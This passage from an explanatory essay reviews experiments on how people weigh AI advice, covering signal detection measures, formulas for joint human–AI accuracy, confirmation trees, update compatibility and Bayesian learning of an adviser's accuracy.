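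Knowing the subject offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

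Wrong advice can also make people more confident. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. The figures below are for participants who earned nothing extra for correct answers.

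| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (three experiments combined) | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 (one experiment) | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Declined to answer (first experiment) | 36% | 6% |

In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI for advice slightly less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. People with the same incentive but no AI reached 33%.

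Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia has some reason to trust one. More capable models the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions. The drop in accuracy still means some people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

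They could not have detected the problem from their own confidence, and other experiments suggest that this is common. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested advice about factual claims in several rhetorical styles and found that people became more confident after every style, including those that didn't improve their accuracy. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, and that the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A judge who follows advice whenever she feels sure of it afterwards may therefore do little better than choosing at random.

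### A threshold and a skill

The chess players who kept their own answers relied too little on advice, and the physicians who followed planted errors relied on it too much, but these faults can both come from how readily a person accepts advice. Suppose a judge has a vague sense of how plausible each recommendation is and accepts those above some threshold. With the same sense of what is plausible, she will accept more correct advice and more wrong advice if she lowers the threshold, and less of both if she raises it.

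*Signal detection theory* separates the threshold from the skill. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where the judge and the adviser initially disagree, using four quantities:

- The *hit rate* (HR) is the share of correct advice that the judge follows.
- The *false alarm rate* (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that she follows.
- *Discrimination* (d′) is now a number, which is zero if she follows correct and wrong advice equally often.
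- *Response bias*, written c, is her general leaning. It is positive if she tends to reject advice and negative if she tends to accept it.

The last two follow from the first two:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −[z(HR) + z(FAR)] / 2

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A judge who follows 50% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice has z-values of 0 and −0.52, so her discrimination is 0.52 and her response bias is 0.26.

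Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes a study in which 416 people checked an AI's answers. They caught 20.6% of the errors with an AI assistant's help, compared with 36.7% without it. Yet their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also approved more of the correct answers. Much of the apparent loss of skill at spotting errors could therefore be a greater bias towards approving answers.

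### How accurate the judge and adviser are together

Berger and colleagues use these rates to calculate how often a judge is right after seeing advice. Let p_H be the judge's accuracy alone and p_A the adviser's:

accuracy with advice = p_H × p_A + p_H × (1 − p_A) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_A × HR

The three terms cover questions that both get right, questions where the judge rightly rejects wrong advice, and questions where she drops her own wrong answer for a correct one. With a judge who is right 60% of the time, an adviser who is right 90% of the time, a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 30%, this gives

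0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54 + 0.042 + 0.18 = 0.762

The judge gains 16.2 points from the advice but ends up 13.8 points below the adviser. In the next table, her discrimination stays at 0.52 and only her threshold changes.

| Response bias | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 23% | 10% | 67.7% |
| 0.26 | 50% | 30% | 76.2% |
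| 0 | 60% | 40% | 79.3% |
| −1.00 | 90% | 77% | 87.7% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

This judge becomes more accurate as she accepts more advice, even though she also accepts more wrong advice. She has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but it barely helps her here. Even the best possible threshold for accepting advice would make her less than 0.01 percentage points more accurate than accepting everything.

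If the adviser's accuracy rises to 99% and the judge behaves as before, her final accuracy is 0.594 + 0.0042 + 0.198, or 79.6%. That is only 3.4 points higher, although the adviser makes a tenth as many mistakes. A perfect adviser would bring her to just 80%, because she would still reject half of the advice that could have corrected her.

The formula also shows when keeping the judge involved is better than using the adviser alone:

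(1 − FAR) / (1 − HR) > [(1 − p_H) × p_A] / [p_H × (1 − p_A)]

The left side is how many times more likely the judge is to reject wrong advice than correct advice. The right side is the odds that the adviser is right when the two disagree. As in the earlier discussion of private evidence, these odds are 6 with the 90% adviser and 66 with the 99% adviser. In the example, the left side is only 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4.

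All of this assumes that the judge and the adviser err independently, and that the judge never changes an answer the adviser agrees with. If they tend to miss the same questions, she has fewer chances to correct the adviser. If she misses every question that the 90% adviser misses, rejecting advice can never help her.

Real judges are similar to the one in the example. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's first answers, they followed it in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. That corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.43 and a response bias of about 0.63, so these people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also rejected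 too much advice.

### Explanations that raise both rates

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation helps people choose better. The study involved 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications and judged whether the asking prices were reasonable or too high. An AI gave a verdict on every listing, and Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that it was right on exactly 75% of them.

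Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, or a written explanation, or both.

| | Verdict only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the extra information were more accurate because they followed the AI more often and the AI was usually right. The extra information barely widened the gap between how often participants followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. Participants gave no first answer, so these rates cover all listings and aren't directly comparable with those of Berger and colleagues. Even the better-informed group would have been eight points more accurate if they had accepted every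 verdict.

If the AI had been right on only a quarter of the listings and people had followed it at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen from about 50% to 46%.

Participants treated agreement between the two separate assessments as a sign that the verdict was right. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the rate of following correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the AI to be equally accurate in both situations, so agreement didn't indicate whether the verdict was right. Participants couldn't have known this, and agreement is often a good sign, but here both assessments came from the same model and may have shared its errors.

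Written explanations seem to have been less harmful than separate assessments. They made people more likely to follow correct advice and did not clearly change how often people rejected wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues still found no evidence that the explanations made people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, perhaps because they described how the AI had reasoned but gave people no new way to check the car's price.

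### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues propose the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a procedure that doesn't require anyone to judge advice. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer.

Under the earlier assumptions, and if both people are equally accurate, the formula becomes

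accuracy of the tree = p_H × p_A + p_H × (1 − p_A) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_A × p_H

When people are right 60% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 79.2% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, the tree's rises to 83.5%. The judge who receives advice is right 76.2% and 79.6% of the time in the same two cases.

Berger and colleagues used answers that people had already given without AI to calculate how the tree would have done in their ten datasets. It was more accurate than advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The advantage was largest for the weakest people, at eight points, and was about two points for the strongest. However, the tree takes up a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

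| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person given advice | Tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided with the AI when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |

The tree seems to work mainly because it sides with the AI more often, and the AI is usually right. Berger and colleagues attribute its success partly to people's poor discrimination when they receive advice, but the tiebreakers' rates correspond to a discrimination of about 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of people who received advice. The bias, however, fell from 0.63 to about −0.31.

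For the same reason, the tree fails when the tiebreaker isn't reasonably good at the task. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, and some forms of advice with explanations beat the tree. Advice also beats the tree if the AI is much more accurate than people and they already accept most of what it recommends. For example, the judge above with a response bias of −1.00 reaches 87.7% accuracy with the 90% accurate adviser, well ahead of the tree.

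### Pairs that do worse than the AI alone

Researchers in this area often ask whether a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and measured differences in *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference (g) |
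|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but where the AI was better than the human, the pair did worse than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis*, a 2026 update by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI. Pairs again did better than humans alone (+0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35), though fewer than a tenth of the comparisons included a test of the AI alone.

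Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with two tasks that used the same experimental design. The last column below shows what the formula predicts for a judge with the 50% hit rate and 30% false alarm rate used earlier.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Pair | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
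| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 67% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 81% |

A person who chose equally well in both tasks would score six points below the AI on hotel reviews and roughly match their own unaided accuracy on birds. Part of the contrast therefore arises because rejecting advice is usually right when the human is more accurate than the AI. But the formula leaves nine points of the bird result unexplained, which supports the idea that the people judging birds were also better at choosing when to follow the AI.

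Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a related result that doesn't need the independence assumption. Suppose a pair always keeps an answer both partners agree on, and the AI is the more accurate partner. Then the pair is more accurate than the AI alone if and only if the human is right more often than wrong when she overrules it. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in four of the seven medical datasets, and the clinicians didn't meet this condition in any of the four. In a study of heart recordings, for instance, clinicians who kept their own answer against the AI were right 71 times and wrong 102 times.

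Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that clinicians corrected the AI readily, and that the pair did worse than the AI mainly because clinicians also rejected so much correct advice. In those four studies, clinicians rejected the AI's advice about 86% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them, and followed it only about 34% of the time when it rightly did so.

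### What changes as the gap widens

Suppose the adviser is right on 99% of 1,000 questions, the judge is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. The judge knows the answer to six of the adviser's ten mistakes and rejects the advice on about four of them. She also rejects about 198 correct recommendations that would have fixed her own errors. She would be right far more often if she always deferred. Her way of overruling the adviser is worthwhile only if preventing a mistake matters at least about 47 times as much as losing a correct recommendation. That may be true when the mistakes could kill someone and the lost recommendations would only have saved time.

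Four is probably too generous, because a strong adviser's mistakes are unlikely to be spread randomly across questions. A weak adviser gets some easy questions wrong, and people can catch those mistakes. As an adviser improves, its remaining mistakes will tend to be on questions that people also find hard. Berger and colleagues' data already show signs of this. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, a tiebreaker who had not seen the AI's answer chose the same wrong answer slightly more than half the time.

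So as the capability gap widens, it becomes harder for the judge to do better on average than she would by always deferring, but the errors she accepts by deferring become the ones she is least able to detect. The formula also doesn't cover errors of omission, because if an adviser fails to mention a problem that the judge hasn't noticed either, she has no recommendation to reject.

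## Expectations formed on weaker systems

People learn when to trust an adviser partly by watching it succeed and fail. A doctor may find that an AI system is reliable on common diseases and poor on rare ones, and decide to check it only on the rare ones. But developers keep replacing their systems, usually with more capable ones, and her expectations are based on the old one. She may then trust the new system where it makes mistakes, or reject its good advice on cases the old system would have got wrong.

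### An update that made people do worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who decides which patients should enter a costly support programme when they leave hospital. An AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted. After a year, the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and she doesn't know about these errors.

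Suppose the old system made 50 errors in 1,000 patients, and the doctor knew where to look and caught 40 of them, so ten got through. The new system makes only 20 errors, but they all concern elderly patients, whom she no longer checks. All 20 get through, so her decisions are worse even though the system has improved.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labels each object as defective or not. A player who accepts the label earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. She can instead choose "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing, to represent the time spent doing the work herself. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects, only where Marvin failed, for example on every object that was both blue and square.

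Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A player who accepted all of its advice would have earned an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as one who always chose "compute". Players could therefore expect to profit only by knowing when to reject Marvin's advice. One who accepted it for everything except blue squares would have averaged 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the update introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously labelled correctly. Players whose update introduced no new errors did better after it. Those who faced new errors did worse than players who kept the old version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

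The payoffs show how much an outdated rule can cost. The figures below are calculations for extreme cases, not results from the experiment.

| What the player does after the update to 85% | Cents per object |
|---|---|
| Learns the new pattern of errors perfectly | 3.4 |
| Keeps her old rule, and Marvin makes no new errors | 3.2 |
| Accepts everything | 1.0 |
| Keeps her old rule, and all of Marvin's errors are new | 0.2 |

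In the worst case, the player would do better to forget everything she had learned. But the game's payoffs also make harm likely. Even a player who learned the new pattern perfectly would gain only 0.2 cents per object from the update, while each new error she accepted would cost her 16 cents.

### Measuring backward compatibility

Software engineers call an update *backward compatible* if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's expectations. Their *compatibility score* is the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system also gets right:

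compatibility score = cases that both systems get right / cases that the old system got right

Suppose the old system is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 85, and both are right in 72. The score is the share of the old system's correct cases that the new system also gets right, which is 72 / 80 = 0.9. The new system has introduced eight errors and corrected 13 of the old system's 20. A score of 1 would mean no new errors.

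Ordinary training on more data can produce low compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained one set of systems on 200 examples and another on 5,000 to predict whether offenders would commit another crime, whether patients would die in hospital and whether borrowers would fail to repay. The systems trained on more data performed better on every task, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new system was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Systems trained on only 200 examples probably get some answers right by luck, so updates to well-trained systems may be less disruptive.

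Developers can also train for compatibility. A training program normally adjusts a system to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the examples that the old system got right

New errors now count more than errors that the old system also made, and λ sets how much more. In tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible and barely reduced accuracy, but very high compatibility required giving up some accuracy.

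The compatibility score gives every case equal weight, so it can be high even when the new errors fall exactly where a person has stopped checking. If all 20 of the new system's errors in the hospital example are new, the score is still 930 / 950, or about 0.98. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with a particular person's expectations, a stricter test that an update passes if it makes no new errors in the cases where that person already trusts the system.

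Neither measure covers under-reliance. The 13 corrected errors in the example do not affect the score, even though a judge who remembers the old system may keep rejecting its advice in those cases. Misplaced trust may be the greater danger after a small update, but misplaced distrust is likely to be the greater danger after a very large one. If Marvin's accuracy had risen from 80% to 99%, with all the remaining errors new, a player who kept her old rule would lose 0.2 cents per object by accepting those errors, but 0.8 cents by refusing advice about blue squares that was now always right.

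### Noticing a change and recognising a better system

People may not know that their adviser has changed. Developers don't always announce updates, and they may not know how an update affects a particular use. Eyuboglu (2024) gives the example of a newspaper that relies on an image service whose performance worsens on historic photographs, which are common in the newspaper's archives.

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice such changes. They had 252 people each run eight face recognition searches to identify portraits from the American Civil War. Each search used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. After every search except the first, they judged whether the system was the same as in the previous search.

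| | 2017 model | 2021 model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of results | 378 | 20 |
| Share of true matches that the model retrieved | 54% | 76% |
| Participants' rating of its accuracy, from −100 to 100 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| Share of the retrieved matches that participants identified | 56.1% | 62.6% |
| Share of participants' identifications that were correct | 80.6% | 81.1% |

Participants were right in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, no better than guessing. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't. In signal detection terms, they leaned towards reporting a change but had no ability to detect one. The screen showed them how many results each search had produced, and the better model produced about one-nineteenth as many on average, but this difference did not help explain their answers. Participants searched for a different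 portrait almost every time, so it would have been hard to tell whether different results came from the model or the portrait.

The same participants rated the better model as more accurate. A person can rate a system just by seeing how her search went, but to notice a change she has to compare two searches and work out why they differed. Ratings rose by about 24 points with each match that a participant thought she had found, so she could respond to better results without realising that a better model had produced them.

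This supports the idea that people can recognise a better adviser, but only where they can see how good the outcome was. Mohanty and colleagues' participants could compare two faces side by side. A patient who receives a more accurate diagnosis than last year's system would have given may have no similar way to tell that it is better.

A judge who doesn't notice that an adviser has been replaced will also misread its record. Suppose the old system was right on 60 of 100 questions, and the new one has been right on 19 of 20. A judge who thinks they are the same system will count 79 correct answers out of 120, or 66%, and trust the new system far too little.

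The better model only modestly improved how well participants used the results. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but they measured the share of retrieved matches that people identified. The better model also retrieved more matches, so the total benefit was probably larger.

People who are told about a new model may still prefer the old one. In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War portraits could switch between the two models. They preferred the new one for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, and wanted both for the other 19. One user liked the old model's long lists and complained that at least a quarter of the new model's results did not resemble his portrait. The old model returned many more false matches, but a few wrong faces are easier to notice in a short list.

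### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People also carry expectations from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. They chose whether to answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

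If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues consider this a mistake because they think a rational person would start afresh on an unrelated task. That seems too strict, since a system's poor performance on grammar is some evidence about its general quality, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task.

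Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, given how much they had said one right or wrong answer would change their beliefs. The revisions were this small even though participants saw how the AI had done on every question, including those they had answered themselves. In ordinary life, someone who stops asking a system about grammar won't see its later answers, so she may never find out that it has improved.

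Participants' beliefs about the AI strongly influenced whether they used it. Estimating the AI 10 points higher raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, while 10 points more confidence in themselves lowered those odds by about 14%. The AI's actual accuracy in one task affected participants' expectations for the next only through their impression of it. A better system may therefore get little extra use until people believe it is better.

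A few bad errors can have a lasting effect on how people see an AI. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people a simulated AI's answers to 60 questions, along with its confidence in each. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not know the answers. They guessed whether the AI was right and bet up to 10 cents on their guess. For one group, the AI behaved normally for ten questions, was confident but wrong on the next five, and then behaved normally for the remaining 45.

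People who saw the AI make confident errors bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw them. Their guesses were right 78% of the time, compared with 89%, and they went on to earn 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Confident errors in one subject also lowered bets on another. When the AI made them only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that subject and 0.5 cents on the other.

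Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no clear effect on bets. After five errors, participants eventually learned again to judge when the AI was right. In the last 20 questions, their guesses were right 90% of the time, close to the 92% of people who had seen no such errors. But they were still less willing to act on those guesses, betting only 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

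The experiment shows that distrust can last for dozens of questions, but the average session took less than seven minutes, so it doesn't show whether distrust lasts for days. Low bets didn't always mean that participants distrusted the AI's answers, since they could also bet that the AI was wrong. The same AI also made the confident errors and later performed well. Someone who knows that a new system has replaced an old one has less reason to hold the old system's errors against the new one.

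### Reading an AI's mistakes as human mistakes

An error should lower a judge's expectations only to the extent that it predicts errors in the adviser's other answers. When a person gets an easy question wrong, it is strong evidence that they will struggle with harder ones, because someone who can't add fractions is unlikely to be good at calculus. AI systems can fail easy tasks and still do well on harder ones. ChatGPT, for example, passed a business school exam but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

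Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term *human projection* for judging AI by what people find hard. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, and ChatGPT's success was not correlated with how difficult people found a problem. Other participants then predicted how a person or ChatGPT would do. When 10% more people had failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They made some allowance for the difference between people and AI, but they should not have lowered their estimate for ChatGPT at all.

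Participants also drew the same conclusions about ChatGPT as they would have about a person. Their expectations fell most when they saw it fail an easy problem and rose most when they saw it solve a hard one. This can lead to all-or-nothing decisions about whether to use AI. In another experiment, participants assigned two types of problem to either people or an AI. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both types, while people succeeded 78% of the time on the easier type and 23% on the harder one. The best choice was to use the AI only for the harder problems.

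Participants made 60 practice decisions and saw the result of each before they made a final choice. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% chose it for everything and 55% found the best division, compared with 15% and 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The study had only 117 participants, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain, but they suggest that making an AI seem human can make its strengths harder to learn.

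A field experiment found the opposite risk, that people reject a useful system because its mistakes look foolish. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some real failures by Dewey, a parenting chatbot that gave mostly useful answers. The failed answers were all about equally useless, but some were less reasonable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice about baby food is a less reasonable answer than advice about where to install the seat, though neither helps. Of the parents who saw the less reasonable failures, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second.

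Dreyfuss and Raux also modelled what projection would do as a technology improves. In their model, people adopt AI later than they should, then use it even for tasks that people do better. This fits the common experience of dismissing a system over a silly mistake and later being too impressed by its successor, but the result is theoretical and does not come from observing people during such a change.

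Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples in which someone saw a language model's answer to one question and could revise their expectations about another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their expectations. A statistical model trained on the examples predicted that they would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a correct one. If people do generalise more from wrong answers, a weak system's many mistakes affect their expectations about other subjects more readily than its successors' correct answers do.

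Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable system can do worse when people choose what to use it for. Suppose one system can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A person who sees the second system solve a hard calculus problem may reasonably assume that it can solve easier ones too. She then gives it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong and which she would never have given to the first system.

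Vafa and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight language models, the most capable of which was GPT-4. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. GPT-4 scored highest for a user willing to rely on a model she thought more than 50% likely to be right. For a user who required 99%, it narrowly scored lowest, at 0.379 compared with 0.381 to 0.392 for the others. These scores also depend on a statistical estimate of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. The evidence that better models mislead cautious users more is therefore weak, although the calculus example shows how it could happen.

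### Assuming that a new version is better

People may assume that an update is an improvement, rather than hold the old system's failings against the new one, and so accept one that makes things worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) asked 280 people to train an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the program then proposed a new version of the agent. Most participants could compare the two versions in action and choose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

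Some participants compared the two versions on the board where they had just made their corrections, while others compared them on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. When the new version was worse overall, the first group kept the old one only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the second group.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to people's assumption that their feedback always helps. That may be part of the reason, but an update could also have looked better on the board with the corrections while doing worse on the 18 boards the researchers used to measure overall performance. Participants would then have judged what they saw correctly but generalised too far. Expecting an improvement was also sensible, because 65% of updates made the agent better overall in a group that received every update automatically.

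Another experiment suggests that people can set aside earlier impressions of a system when told that it has changed. In *How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems* (2024), 27 people each gave ten commands to three versions of a simulated voice assistant for cars. Before the second and third versions, the researchers told them that the system had been upgraded, regardless of whether its success rate had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Participants' trust depended on how well they thought the current version worked, and their impressions of the first two versions had no detectable effect on their trust in the third.

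With only 27 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its task also let people judge success at once, because a car window either opens or stays shut. Perhaps old expectations fade quickly when people know that a system is new and can see how well it works, and last longer when either condition is missing. That would fit the other results in this section, but no single experiment has compared these situations.

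Explaining how a new system works may not give people an accurate idea of where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one that sometimes suggested sentences with deliberate grammatical errors. Some participants watched a video about how to use the assistant, while the others also learned how it worked. The second group understood the system better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made them trust it too much.

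### A large improvement remains mostly untested

Few experiments seem to have trained people on a weak system and then measured how often they reject correct advice from a far stronger one. In Bansal and colleagues' game, accuracy rose by only five points. Mohanty and colleagues compared two very different models, but participants encountered them in random order, so they didn't first form settled expectations on the weaker one. The voice assistant's success rate could rise from 50% to 90%, but the researchers measured trust, which can be a poor guide to whether people follow advice.

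In a hypothetical example, a judge is right on 60% of all questions. Her AI adviser is right on 95% of routine questions, which make up 70% of the total, and on 40% of unusual ones. She learns to follow it on routine questions and to answer the unusual ones herself. Then a much better system replaces the adviser.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right on routine questions | 95% | 98% |
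| Adviser right on unusual questions | 40% | 95% |
| Judge's accuracy if she follows it only on routine questions | 84.5% | 86.6% |
| Judge's accuracy if she always follows it | 78.5% | 97.1% |

Her rule gained her six points with the old system but loses her 10.5 with the new one. She may not notice, because her results have improved slightly since the update. And if she never asks the new system unusual questions, she will never see it answer them correctly.

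A direct test would give one group practice with a weak adviser and then replace it with a strong one, while another group used the strong adviser from the start. Both groups would then receive identical advice. If the first group rejected more of the correct advice, the difference would measure the effect of the old expectations. The advice would have to include some errors, because people who had used the weak system might also be better at rejecting wrong advice. Telling only some of the first group about the replacement would show whether an announcement alone changes their behaviour. Some participants should be free to decide when to consult the adviser, since people who have given up on a system may never see evidence that it has improved.

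## Correcting the judge step by step or replacing the judge's model

A judge who underestimates a new system may be able to correct her belief gradually by counting how often the system is right. In this *step-by-step correction*, her beliefs change as evidence arrives, but the set of possibilities she considers stays fixed. If the truth lies outside that set, she needs *model replacement*, which means switching to a new set of possibilities or concepts that contains something the old one lacked.

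### Learning an adviser's accuracy from its record

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 90% chance that a new system is right 60% of the time, like the old one, and a 10% chance that it is right 95% of the time. The odds in favour of the higher figure are 1 to 9. She asks the system a series of questions and looks up the correct answers afterwards. By Bayes' rule, each correct answer multiplies her odds by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, because the better system gives correct answers that much more often. After five correct answers in a row, the odds are

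1/9 × (0.95 / 0.60)⁵ = 1.1

so she now thinks it slightly more likely that the system is right 95% of the time.

A wrong answer shifts the odds much more than a right one. The better system errs 5% of the time and the weaker one 40%, so each error divides the odds by eight. If the judge's odds are 11 to 1 after ten correct answers, one mistake lowers them to about 1.4 to 1. But a system that is right 95% of the time makes few mistakes. After 19 correct answers out of 20, the odds are 86 to 1 in its favour.

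Real judges learn more slowly. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people revised their estimates only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. If this judge gives each answer half its proper weight, multiplying her odds by the square root of 1.58 each time, she still passes even odds, but only after ten correct answers in a row.

It does more harm to leave the system's true accuracy out of the possibilities the judge considers. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, which she hasn't considered. Its errors will lower her odds slightly faster than its successes raise them, and she will become increasingly certain that it is right only 60% of the time. She can avoid this by considering every accuracy from 0 to 100%. It is much harder to list every pattern in where a system might fail, and the players in Bansal and colleagues' game had to learn where Marvin failed.

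### Possibilities the judge has ruled out

If the judge had given the 95% figure a probability of zero, no record could have changed her mind, because zero multiplied by 1.58 is still zero. But if she had given it one chance in a million, 31 correct answers in a row would have brought the odds past even.

People may rule out a kind of ability, even if they rarely rule out a particular success rate. Someone who is certain that a machine can only repeat what people have written will look for another explanation when it solves a new problem, such as that the solution was in its training data or that somebody helped. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) argues that it can be rational to protect a main belief with such *auxiliary hypotheses*, on which a failed prediction can be partly blamed. The suspicion is often reasonable, since models do sometimes see test questions in training. The judge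 can check it by asking questions that nobody had written when the model was trained. If she instead finds a new excuse after every success, she is treating her main belief as certain, whatever probability she says she gives it.

### Scoring the adviser by one's own opinion

The judge in the first example looked up the answers. Often nobody has an answer key, and she can only count how often the adviser says what she would have said. Suppose she is right on 60% of yes/no questions and the adviser on 95%, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

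0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%

of questions. Another adviser might be right only 60% of the time but share most of her mistakes. If both are right on 55% of questions and both wrong on 35%, they agree on 90%.

The table shows what she would conclude about each adviser after 20 typical questions if she starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the adviser is right 95% of the time.

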